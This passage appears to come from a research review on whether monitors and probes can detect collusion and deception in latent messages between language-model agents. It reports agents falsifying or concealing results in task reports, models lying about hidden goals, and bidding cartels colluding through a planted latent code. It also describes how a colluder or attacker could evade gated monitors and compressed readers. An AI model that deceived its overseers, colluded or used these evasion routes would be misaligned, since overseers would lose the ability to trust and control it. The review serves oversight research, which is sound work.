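In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in October on diffusion language models, which revise a whole draft over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained a channel that compresses the sender's state into four vectors of 128 numbers each. In one task, one agent knew which of ten table slots to look up and the other had the table. In another task, based on the QASC science questions, each agent had one of the two facts needed for the answer.

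| Test | Own message | Another question's message | Zeros or no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: private pairings, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 11% | 2% |
| Cheng and colleagues: private pairings, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85% | 24% | 0% |
| Cheng and colleagues: GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues: medical exam questions, Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% |
| Gazzaev and colleagues: table look-up, Dream-7B | 100% | 0% | 9.8% |
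| Gazzaev and colleagues: QASC with divided facts, Dream-7B | 80.8% | 46.8% | 72.6% |

The content mattered a great deal when the sender had private information. With Qwen3-8B, the wrong cache brought accuracy well below the 23–25% that the receiver scored with an irrelevant set of pairings, because the receiver followed the wrong cache. About 64% of its answers matched the other question's label, against 21–23% with the irrelevant pairings. Gazzaev and colleagues saw the same in a more direct test, where Dream-7B's answer changed to match every time they changed the relevant entry in the sender's table.

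On standard benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues found almost no effect from swapping the receiver's cache for one from a different question. Across three Qwen3 sizes, accuracy with the right cache differed from accuracy with a swapped one by −0.4 to +1.5 points. Their statistical test ruled out effects larger than 2.8 points, the average advantage over text that LatentMAS's developers had claimed. Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no detectable effect either, but its results were too variable to rule one out. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by 0.4, so blanking a message is not enough to test whether the receiver uses its content.

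In a further test on the same task, Cheng and colleagues put the private pairings into the receiver's own prompt as text, and the receiver then answered every question correctly whichever cache it received. With perfect scores, the test could have missed small effects of the cache, but the result fits the idea that a receiver relies on a message mainly for information it doesn't already have.

Even when the receiver needs the information, the link may fail to deliver it. Cheng and colleagues ran the private-pairings test on C2C, which uses a trained link between two different Qwen models. The receiver scored about 23% whether it got the right cache or the wrong one. KVComm, which sends the cache from only some layers (11 of 36 here), scored 31–33% with the right cache and 22–23% with the wrong one. A probe on the sender's state could therefore read the pairings even when the receiver gets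 little or nothing it can use.

*LatBridge* (2026), also from October, made the substitution harder to notice by taking replacement vectors from another example in the same mathematics subject or household task type. Even so, the scores of its Llama receivers fell from 10.0% to 0.8% on one benchmark and from 21.8% to 6.5% on the other, so the details of the message mattered, not only the type of task. Like Gazzaev and colleagues' channel, this system uses a trained interface, so these results show that latent messages can carry usable content, but not that agents will develop them on their own.

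### When the agents disagree

Messages can also strongly influence a receiver without changing average accuracy much, if they lead it to correct some answers and spoil others. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer each question alone, then held those initial answers fixed and let one agent revise its own after receiving another's message. On medical exam questions where one Qwen3-4B agent was right and the other wrong, a receiver that got no message corrected 7% of its wrong answers and kept 98% of its right ones. With a LatentMAS-style message from the agent that disagreed with it, the receiver corrected 70% of its wrong answers but kept only 33% of its right ones. Estimated accuracy over all questions changed only from 70.3% to 69.9%.

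This audit did not swap messages, so it cannot separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message as cleanly as the others can. But Li and colleagues ran each disagreeing pair in both directions, so both groups contain the same questions. A receiver that ignored the content should have done at least as well when it started with the right answer as when it started with the wrong one. It did much worse, which suggests that it was following the sender.

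The receiver's instructions also changed how much the same messages influenced it. When Li and colleagues told the receiver to check each outside claim against the problem before deciding, wrong senders misled it in 22% of cases instead of 67%.

### Consequences for monitoring

A probe can raise an alarm over content that the receiver ignores. The alarm may still be worth investigating, since a proposal to collude is a warning about the sender even if nobody acts on it. But it doesn't show that the message caused the receiver's next action. To test that, the overseer can run a matched control, which Kaur and colleagues build into their auction monitor, by rerunning the receiver with an ordinary message in place of the original. A receiver that samples its answers can change them by chance, so one rerun may not be enough. It is more reliable to compare the receiver's probabilities for each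 action under the original message and several ordinary replacements. The result applies only to the receiver's current prompt, as Li and colleagues' experiment with different instructions shows.

The opposite error is harder to detect, because a message can change behaviour through features that no probe was trained on. In an extreme case, Yang and colleagues replaced the latent vectors with random noise of the same magnitude, and the 4B model's average accuracy fell from 72.9% to about 43%. The noise contained no lie, plan or instruction, so we would not expect a probe trained to detect those to flag it.

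An attacker can deliberately exploit the same gap. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small transformer to read facts from KV caches passed between two Qwen3-4B agents. The caches affected the receiver, since changing one private fact moved its probability of giving the target answer by 13.8 points. To keep the reader's input manageable, a fixed linear function first compresses the cache from four layers. An attacker can change whatever the compression discards, like the zero-weight number in the earlier example, without changing the reader's input, while the receiver still processes the full cache. When attacks were limited to such changes, the receiver gave the attacker's chosen answer and the message passed the check 69% of the time. Reading the receiver's hidden state instead of the message reduced this to 58%. An overseer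 could use a matched control to expose the influence without knowing which feature carried it, but would first need a reason to rerun that interaction.

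## Can a monitor flag collusion carried in latent messages?

The most direct evidence comes from an auction experiment that Kaur and colleagues published in August 2026. Their monitor, Verifiable Latent Alignments (VLA), checks whether a latent message looks unusual and whether it changed the receiver's bid. It separated collusive from innocent cases almost perfectly when both bidders ran the same model, and less well when they ran different ones. But the experiment tested only one collusive code, and the most informative part of the monitor requires knowing how the receiver would have behaved without the message.

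### The auction and its six conditions

The auction runs in NandaTown, an open-source simulator in which AI agents trade, vote and bid. An auctioneer announces an item and a base price, and each bidder scores a list of possible bids and posts one. Cartel members have instructions to keep bids low. For each item, a fixed schedule pairs them, and one member of each pair sends the other a latent message. Each exchange and the receiver's bid form one case for the monitor.

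The collusive message came from the researchers, not the agents. They searched beforehand for a vector that makes the lowest bid more likely, and used it in place of the sender's own. They also told the receiver to expect a private continuous state and work out the strategic intent behind it.

A low bid in this setup could come from the code, from the cartel instructions or simply from the presence of an extra vector. Six matched conditions help to separate these causes:

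| Condition | What happens | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No cartel instructions and no latent message | Baseline of honest bidding |
| Neutral latent | The sender passes on an ordinary message | Shows the effect of having a channel at all |
| Text collusion | Cartel intent appears in public text, and the latent message is ordinary | Tests collusion through an open channel |
| Latent collusion | The receiver gets the fixed code | The attack itself |
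| Neutral replacement | The receiver gets an ordinary message from the same partner in place of the code | Removes the code but keeps a message |
| Blocked latent | Cartel instructions remain, but the message never arrives | Removes the message but keeps the motive |

Comparing latent collusion with the blocked condition is the most useful, because the cartel has the same motive in both. But Kaur and colleagues report the harm relative to independent bidding. Compared with independent bidding, the share of low bids (within 5 credits of the base price) rose by 56 to 63 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini, and revenue fell by 11 to 12 credits. For Vicuna-7B, the share rose by only 17 points and revenue hardly changed. Independent bidders have neither the cartel instructions nor the code, so these figures combine the effects of both.

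### Three layers of evidence

Layer 1 is the neutral-only monitor from the earlier section on probes. Its score $S_1$ for a vector $x$ of $m$ numbers is the average squared distance from ordinary messages, measured in standard deviations. The vector joins the sender's message to one taken from the receiver. In a blocked case, the sender's part is the message the sender would have delivered, so a withheld code can score as high as a delivered one.

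Layer 2 measures what the message did to the receiver. The receiver gives every possible bid $a$ a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p(a)$. VLA compares these with the probabilities $q(a)$ from a matched control, in which the same receiver faced the same task without the suspect message:

$$S_2 = \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_q[a] - \mathbb{E}_p[a]\big) + 5\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

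The first term is the fall in the average bid, and it is zero if the message raised bids. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so it also responds to changes that leave the average unchanged. The preferred control is the blocked condition, followed by the neutral message and then independent bidding. If there is no exact match, VLA averages the available controls.

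Suppose the possible bids are 50, 60 and 70 credits. Without the message, the receiver gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for an average bid of 63. With the message, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the average falls to 54, so the first term is 9. The divergence is about 0.63, which multiplied by five adds 3.2, for a total score of about 12.2. A message that moved the probabilities to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would raise the average bid and score only about 0.4.

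Layer 2 needs no examples of attacks, but somebody has to specify which actions are harmful, such as lower bids in this auction or higher prices in a cartel of suppliers. The possible actions must also be few enough to list and score, as they are in an auction but not when an agent writes code.

Layer 3 uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a vector with a few active features from a larger set and then rebuilds the vector from them. Kaur and colleagues trained theirs only on neutral messages and let at most $k = 16$ features be active at once. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector, $A$ the set of active features, $\mathcal{F}$ the features that ever appeared in neutral training messages and $\hat{p}(j)$ how often feature $j$ appeared there, the score is

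$$S_3 = \frac{1}{m}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + |A \setminus \mathcal{F}| + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in A} -\log \hat{p}(j)$$

The three terms measure how badly the network rebuilds the vector, how many active features are new, and how rare the active features are on average. For example, a message might have a rebuilding error of 0.4 and 16 active features, of which 14 each appear in half of all neutral messages and two have never appeared in one. If the software treats a new feature as having a frequency of 0.001, the score is 0.4 + 2 + 1.47, or about 3.9.

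Kaur and colleagues present Layer 3 as a way to help a person understand an alarm, not as a standalone detector. They report only its scores and do not describe what any of the features meant.

### Combining the layers

Each layer has a cut-off $T_i$ at the 95th percentile of its neutral scores. In the sequential version of the monitor, a message reaches the second layer only if it exceeds the first cut-off, and the third only if it also exceeds the second. To rank messages, VLA divides each score by its cut-off to get $r_i = S_i/T_i$ and then computes

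$$S_{\text{seq}} = \begin{cases} \min(r_1,\,0.999) & \text{if the message fails layer 1}\\ 1+\min(r_2,\,0.999) & \text{if it passes layer 1 and fails layer 2}\\ 2+\min(r_3,\,0.999) & \text{if it passes layers 1 and 2 and fails layer 3}\\ 3+r_3 & \text{if it passes all three}\end{cases}$$

The continuous version has no gates and adds up $\log(1+r_i)$ over the three layers. The two versions can rank the same messages very differently, as four invented examples show:

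| Message | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Sequential score | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.99 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 3.50 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.76 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.49 |

Message A changes the receiver's behaviour most. The continuous version ranks it first, but the sequential version ranks it last because it falls within Layer 1's normal range. A colluder who can keep a message within that range can therefore evade the whole sequential monitor, however strongly the message affects the bid.

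In return, the gates should reduce false alarms. If the three layers made independent errors, only about one ordinary message in 8,000 would pass all three cut-offs. The errors are probably not independent, because Layers 1 and 3 score the same vector. Kaur and colleagues report only AUROCs, not the false-positive rate or recall at these cut-offs.

### Results for pairs of bidders

The main test used the same four model families as the harm figures above. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four same-family pairs and over 36 combinations of different families and links.

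| Score | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential gate | 0.993 | 0.854 |
| Continuous sum | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| Layer 1 alone | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Layer 2 alone | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Layer 3 alone | 0.781 | 0.629 |

Within a family, the gate did far better than any layer alone, with scores between 0.988 and 1.000. This can happen if the layers raise false alarms on different cases. If an innocent message is only unusual, or only changes the bid, the gate ranks it below a message that does both. Layer 2 alone scored 0.994 for Mistral but 0.735 for both Phi and Qwen.

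These AUROCs count both text collusion and latent collusion as positive. This is an odd way to test a monitor of latent messages, because in the text cases the latent message is ordinary and a person could find the collusion in the transcript. If the two kinds of case are equally common, as the matched design suggests, the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for text collusion and latent collusion. Neither can exceed 1, so the same-family pooled mean of 0.993 implies an AUROC of at least 0.986 for latent collusion alone, and pooling makes almost no difference. For different families, the AUROC for latent collusion alone could be anywhere from 0.708 to 1.000.

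Pairs from different families needed a link, which Kaur and colleagues call an adapter. They fitted three kinds, all on neutral messages only. In the first, ridge regression, the rows of $X$ are sender vectors, the rows of $Y$ are the matching receiver vectors, and the fit minimises

$$\|XW + \mathbf{1}b - Y\|_F^2 + \lambda\|W\|_F^2$$

This link can rotate, stretch and skew the sender's vectors, while the $\lambda$ term discourages large weights. The second, a Procrustes link, mainly rotates and reflects them, so it preserves more of the original geometry. The third is a small neural network that compresses each vector to 32 numbers as an intermediate step. It can learn curved relationships but overfits more easily. With the gate, the three links scored 0.851, 0.853 and 0.857, so the choice of link made little difference.

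The score may be lower across families because monitors often lose accuracy when developers move them between models. The code may also have failed to reach the receiver in a usable form, since Cheng and colleagues found that a trained link between two Qwen models delivered almost nothing the receiver could use. Such cases would still count as collusion, so missing them would lower the monitor's score. The study reports changes in bids only for same-family pairs, so its results cannot distinguish these explanations.

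### Markets with up to 100 bidders

A second experiment used larger markets and ran every bidder on Qwen3-0.6B. Only latent collusion counts as positive here, while the independent, neutral and blocked cases count as negative. This makes it the cleaner test of whether VLA can detect the code. Layer 3 has no column because its scores were identical to Layer 1's in every market.

| Bidders | Cartel share | Messages monitored | Load | Test groups | Gate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
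|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 2 | 0.333% | 2 | 0.917 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 20% | 4 | 0.667% | 4 | 0.958 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 10% | 4 | 0.163% | 4 | 0.958 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 0.408% | 10 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 75 | 10% | 8 | 0.144% | 8 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 75 | 20% | 14 | 0.252% | 12 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.101% | 10 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
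| 100 | 20% | 20 | 0.202% | 12 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

The load is the number of monitored messages divided by the number of ordered pairs of bidders. In a market of 100 bidders with a 10% cartel, the ten members form five pairs for each of two items, which makes ten messages. Each of the 100 bidders could write to 99 others, so the load is 10/(100 × 99) = 0.101%. This percentage tends to fall as the market grows because possible pairs increase much faster than cartel messages.

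The monitoring load is low only because the experiment's schedule fixes who communicates, and every monitored pair belongs to the cartel. A platform would not know who the members are. If all 100 bidders could message one another, it would have to monitor up to 9,900 directed connections or find a way to narrow the search. Kaur and colleagues did not test monitoring only a sample of the messages.

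The detection scores also come from very few cases. Each test group holds one collusive case and its three matched innocent ones, and the table's AUROCs are averages over these groups. The tests scored only 62 collusive cases across all eight markets. In the smallest market, holding out one group leaves a single neutral message to fit Layer 1 and set the cut-offs, and because one message has no spread, almost anything else will look abnormal. Each of the gate's three scores below 1.000 matches what a single tie in one group would produce.

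Each collusive case is also compared only with its own three controls, not with messages from other pairs, so the averages don't show whether one cut-off would work for a whole market.

Layer 2 accounts for nearly all the success in these markets. It ranked the code above every innocent case, while Layer 1 scored no better than guessing in the three smallest settings and 0.667 in the others. Layer 2's result is not very surprising, because the researchers optimised the code to make the lowest bid more likely, and the first term of Layer 2 measures a fall in the average bid. One of the three innocent cases, the blocked one, is also the preferred control. If the software compares that case with itself, its Layer 2 score must be zero.

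The experiment tested only one code, which further limits the conclusions. Another code might be subtler, take effect over several rounds, or tell the receiver when to bid instead of how much. The receiver's instructions probably also strengthened the attack, since Li and colleagues' receivers responded very differently to the same messages when their instructions changed. The experiment therefore shows that VLA can detect a strong, known effect on a receiver that expects a message, but not how well VLA would detect a code that agents had developed themselves.

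### Getting a control when it matters

Every case scored in the experiment came with a record of what the receiver did without the message. A deployed system would have to rerun the receiver without the message to get that comparison, though the sequential gate would limit reruns to messages that Layer 1 had flagged. To prevent a harmful bid, the platform would also have to hold the bid until the rerun finished.

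Denamganaï (2026) shows in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* that reruns can work from ordinary logs, though with agents that talk in text. In a simulated market, one seller used the first letter of a message to tell another whether to hold or lower its price. Denamganaï replayed the second seller's recorded prompts with the message reworded but its meaning unchanged, then gave the same prompts to an outsider, a fresh copy of the model without the secret instructions. The test score is how much the rewording changes the second seller's actions minus how much it changes the outsider's. The score was 0.59 when the first seller used only the code. When the message also stated an intention, the score was 0.48 if the intention agreed with the first letter and 0.53 if it disagreed. In the three conditions without a code, the score was between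 −0.10 and −0.01.

The comparison with an outsider has the advantage of ignoring anything that any reader would react to, such as an openly stated intention. But as Denamganaï points out, it detects the use of a private channel, which is not always collusion. It would also be hard to apply to latent messages, since there is no obvious way to reword a vector while keeping its meaning. And a code like the one in the auction acts directly on the model, so it might affect an outsider running the same model as much as the partner.

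Any rerun requires access to the receiver. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) uses the example of a procurement platform where competing firms' agents submit bids. The operator sees the agents' messages, tool calls and timing but cannot inspect the firms' models. VLA would not work there unless the firms agreed to run their agents on the platform's machines.

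### Replacing a suspect message

Where the platform does have access, it can also intervene. Kaur and colleagues replaced the receiver's incoming message with a matched neutral one and reran senders under a neutral prompt. When they did this for all cartel members, low bids fell by 47.3 percentage points and the receivers' bid distributions returned to those of the neutral condition. They caution that this full recovery was guaranteed, because the intervention replays the same neutral runs that define the target. The result checks that the software works but provides little evidence about removing attacks in general.

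Results with partial access are more informative. When replacement was applied to half of the cartel members and the other half's prompts warned against collusion, low bids fell by 28.3 points and the distributions recovered by 70.1%. With warnings alone, low bids fell by 2.0 points and the distributions recovered by 12.4%. A general instruction to all agents cut low bids by 29.5 points, but the distributions recovered by only 2.9%, so the agents bid higher but not as they would have in the neutral condition.

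### Are supervised probes too brittle?

Kaur and colleagues trained VLA on neutral messages because they expect a supervised probe to miss codes that differ from its training examples. Their experiment doesn't test this because it doesn't compare VLA with a supervised probe or a translator. It also uses only one code, so it couldn't show whether a probe misses unfamiliar ones.

Related studies have mixed results, and none of them examined latent messages between agents. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained supervised probes on ordinary runs to detect wrong tool use by a Qwen model. In one condition, where an attack overrode the system instructions, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty detected errors better than the probes did. This supports the worry that probes are brittle, although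 these probes' training data included no attacks.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a flawed rule when it contained others. Detectors fitted only on trusted examples then had to flag the flawed answers. On a Mistral model, a distance measure related to Layer 1 averaged an AUROC of 0.816, while a supervised probe trained to recognise common misconceptions averaged 0.642. The probe was at a disadvantage because the misconceptions were only a proxy for the behaviour it had to detect.

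The same study shows that neutral-only detection can be unreliable. On a Llama model, average scores were around 0.9 for arithmetic but close to 0.5 for questions about city populations and for judging sentiment. A count of new sparse-autoencoder features, much like the second term of Layer 3, had a correlation of 0.99 with the distance measure across datasets and layers. This is consistent with Layers 1 and 3 scoring identically in the larger auctions, and suggests that Layer 3 adds little independent evidence.

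*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the brittleness argument. The paper tests detectors of backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. Its main detector uses 200 clean examples and a distance much like Layer 1's, computed on the change between neighbouring layers. On a Llama model, the researchers also trained classifiers on every type of backdoor except one and tested them on the type left out. The best classifier missed 5.6% of attacks on average, compared with 9.4% for the clean-only detector. Its inputs were the clean-only detector's scores for each layer, so the result also supports combining the two methods.

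Neutral-only monitors are brittle in their own way because they depend on what counts as ordinary. Min and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 10% but got 12–16% in the backdoor tests, and calibration on general instructions did not carry over to email or programming questions. For agents that talk in text, *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) proposes a monitor that flags hidden states far from the normal average. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt this monitor in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), and it flagged 88% of colluding agents but also 85% of agents that had received the same instructions and refused.

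The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how closely the next attack will resemble the known ones, and a test with one fixed code cannot show that. A fairer test would use several independently developed codes, fit a supervised probe on all but one, and compare it with VLA on the remaining code at the same false-positive rate.

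## Can probes flag deception?

Probes can detect many of the outright lies that agents tell in text, but their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of lie. Little evidence exists on how well they detect omissions and evasions, and no published study appears to have trained a deception probe on latent messages. Deception covers many different acts, unlike the single fixed code that the auction monitor in the previous section dealt with, so a probe trained on some of these acts may not recognise the rest.

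### Lies, omissions and evasions

An agent can mislead someone without saying anything false. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of agents doing everyday tasks in simulated apps, distinguish three types of deception by comparing an agent's report with the record of what it saw and did:

- Falsification: the agent makes a claim that the record contradicts. In one task, GLM 5.3 FlashX got only errors when it tried to return Amazon purchases, but reported success and made up the return numbers.
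- Concealment: the agent leaves out an important fact it already knew, in a report that implies completeness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist as requested but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions.
- Equivocation: the agent uses evasive or downplaying language about a problem it has seen. An example would be describing a failed payment as "a small hiccup".

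An agent that fails and honestly reports the failure is not being deceptive. The definitions also don't require proof of intent, which would be hard to get from a language model.

Most probe research looks only for statements that the model itself believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls these knowing falsehoods and explicitly excludes statements that are misleading but true. A high score on a test of knowing falsehoods is therefore weak evidence that a probe can detect concealment.

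### What would make a latent message deceptive?

An overseer can't check a vector for truth as they would a sentence, because a vector isn't a statement. In the earlier example of the selling agent with a failed inspection report, one workable definition is that the agent's latent message is deceptive if it leads the buyer to treat the product as sound. The buyer is most vulnerable to deception when the agents hold different private evidence, like the specialists that Brito and Baquero studied, because it can't check the message against its own prompt.

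Under another definition, a latent message is deceptive if it disagrees with the text sent beside it. The two definitions can give different results. If the seller's text and vector both falsely convey that the product is sound, they agree but mislead the buyer. If the text is false and the vector is accurate, the buyer may learn the truth while the person reading the log is deceived.

Concealment is harder to define for latent messages. A sender that passes on its whole KV cache, including the entries for its prompt, also passes on the inspection report and can't conceal it unless something alters the cache. But a sender that passes on only a single vector leaves out most of what it knows, even when it is honest.

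Researchers also need labels to train a probe. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes truths about the input, truths about the hidden state, and truths about the model's processing, such as its plans. Researchers can check only the first kind without already knowing what information the model holds. They can plant an inspection report in the sender's context and know it was there, but they can't similarly check whether the sender intended to mislead.

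### From the first probes to Liars' Bench

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They gave a model the same factual statements with instructions to be honest and with instructions to be dishonest, then fitted logistic regression to the model's hidden states to tell the two apart. The probe scores each token of a new answer and averages those scores. They reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

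*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code set the cut-off from individual token scores instead of each answer's average score. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

They also tested the probe on models trained to lie. One model acts on a belief that the user is a woman, for example by using feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies induced by prompts to 0.52 on trained lies. This measure averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but a cut-off set on ordinary answers no longer separated them.

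*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on many kinds of lies, and existing detectors were close to chance in many of its settings. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) retested four settings in *Beyond Liars' Bench* with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained a logistic-regression probe on direct fabrications and measured its AUROC at two depths in the model. The last column gives results for a probe trained and tested within the same setting, using hidden states from a follow-up question about deception.

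| What the model lies about | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Trained on the same setting, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is human or an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing. In 87% of pairs, the probe gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie. Reversing the scores would help, but an overseer wouldn't know to do that without labelled examples of this kind of lie. The last column shows that the model contains information separating lies from honest answers, so the failure comes mainly from transferring a probe from one kind of lie to another.

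Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the multiple-choice answers from Llama 3.3, and its judgments differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels.

Probes can also learn something that merely accompanies lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In tests like this, nearly all earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, probably because honesty and following instructions usually coincide in their training data. A wider question is whether probes respond to an agent's situation instead of its act.

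A probe built to avoid these confusions did much better. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it partly on examples where the model's instructions required a wrong answer. They tested it on true and false answers given under the same false persona, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3, the probe's AUROC was 0.976, compared with 0.438 for one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes.

These failures support Kaur and colleagues' worry that supervised probes are brittle. But more varied training data may help, so the failures don't show that supervised probes have to be narrow.

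### Do larger probes generalise better?

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources. Their largest probe is a small transformer that combines hidden states from six layers and many tokens. After an agent acts, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's score when the answer is "Yes" with its score when the answer is "No". Taking the difference removes some of the surrounding context's influence.

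The probes did well at detecting agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task during ordinary work. On SHADE-Arena, a test of this kind of sabotage, the best probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes' advantage is small, but they take far less compute to run.

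A more informative test for latent messages used two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal. Only one of them had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. The probe separated their hidden states with an AUROC of 0.995, and at its preset cut-off it had 94% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. The probe could have detected some other difference between the two separately trained models, but in another test the probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

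This matters because the shared denial is a case the transcript doesn't settle. As Denamganaï argues, such cases are the only ones where a monitor with access to a model's internals can outperform one that reads the transcript.

These results conflict with those of Moustafa and colleagues, who found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set for their probe. They trained a linear probe on only 1,000 of those examples, so the amount of data and the probe's design may explain the difference. But Hollinsworth and colleagues' collection leaves out misleading omissions, so it doesn't show whether more data would enable probes to detect them. Most of the collection's examples are also artificial.

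### AgentDecept's probes on replayed transcripts

AgentDecept is closer to the reports agents write during real work. Its 477 task variants put agents under pressure, for example through a manager's order, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An AI judge labels each run by comparing the agent's report with the record. Among runs with a clear verdict, the judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

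Zhang and colleagues then fed the recorded runs through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed its hidden states at layer 27. They therefore probed a different model as it read the transcript, not a message or the agent that wrote it. They trained one logistic-regression probe for each type of deception and scored each run by its highest-scoring token. Because real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, they added synthetic dialogues to the training data.

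The results below come from real Gemini runs. The combined detector raises an alarm if any of the three probes does.

| Target | Deceptive / other runs | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three types | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe ranked runs very well, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it flagged only seven of the 37 deceptive runs, a recall of 18.9%. The figures are also uncertain because there were so few deceptive runs. The 56.8%, for example, represents 21 runs and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41–71%.

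The combined test included only two deceptive runs without a falsification, so it provides almost no evidence about how well probes detect concealment or equivocation. Adding the other two probes reduced the number of runs caught at the 5% setting from 37 to 29. When any of three probes can trigger an alarm, each probably needs a stricter cut-off to keep the overall false-positive rate the same.

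Another limitation is that the labels came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the scores measure agreement with its verdicts. GLM-4.7-Flash also only read the reports, so the probe could work without GLM-4.7-Flash itself lying. The probe may have detected a visible contradiction between a report and an earlier tool result. With latent messages, an overseer often wouldn't have a transcript like this to replay.

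### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a platform carries 100,000 messages, 100 of them deceptive, and the falsification probe performs as it did in AgentDecept. At the 2% setting, it would catch 57 deceptive messages and raise 1,998 false alarms.

| False-positive rate | Deceptive messages caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
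| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the correct ones, so an even smaller share of the remaining alarms is correct. For half the alarms to be correct with recall still at 56.8%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.06%.

If 10,000 of the 100,000 messages were deceptive instead of 100, about three-quarters of the alarms at the 2% setting would be for deceptive messages. Deceptive runs made up a similar share (11%) of the falsification test, but an overseer shouldn't expect so many in ordinary traffic.

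The example is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues measured recall per run but false positives per turn. A harmless run has several chances to trigger an alarm, so the false-positive rate per run could be higher than 2%. The AUROC of 0.979 limits how much higher, because it means that harmless runs score higher than deceptive ones in only 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of deceptive runs score below the cut-off, and any harmless run that triggers an alarm scores higher than all of these. So at most 0.021/0.432, or about 5%, of harmless runs can trigger an alarm. At that rate, only about 1% of the alarms in the example would be right.

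### What would have to hold for latent messages?

A probe can flag deception only if the sender forms some internal sign of it. The probes described above work on the tokens of a false statement or of an answer to a follow-up question, and a sender taking silent steps may produce neither. The link could also turn an accurate hidden state into a misleading input, and even a perfect probe on the sender would not detect the problem.

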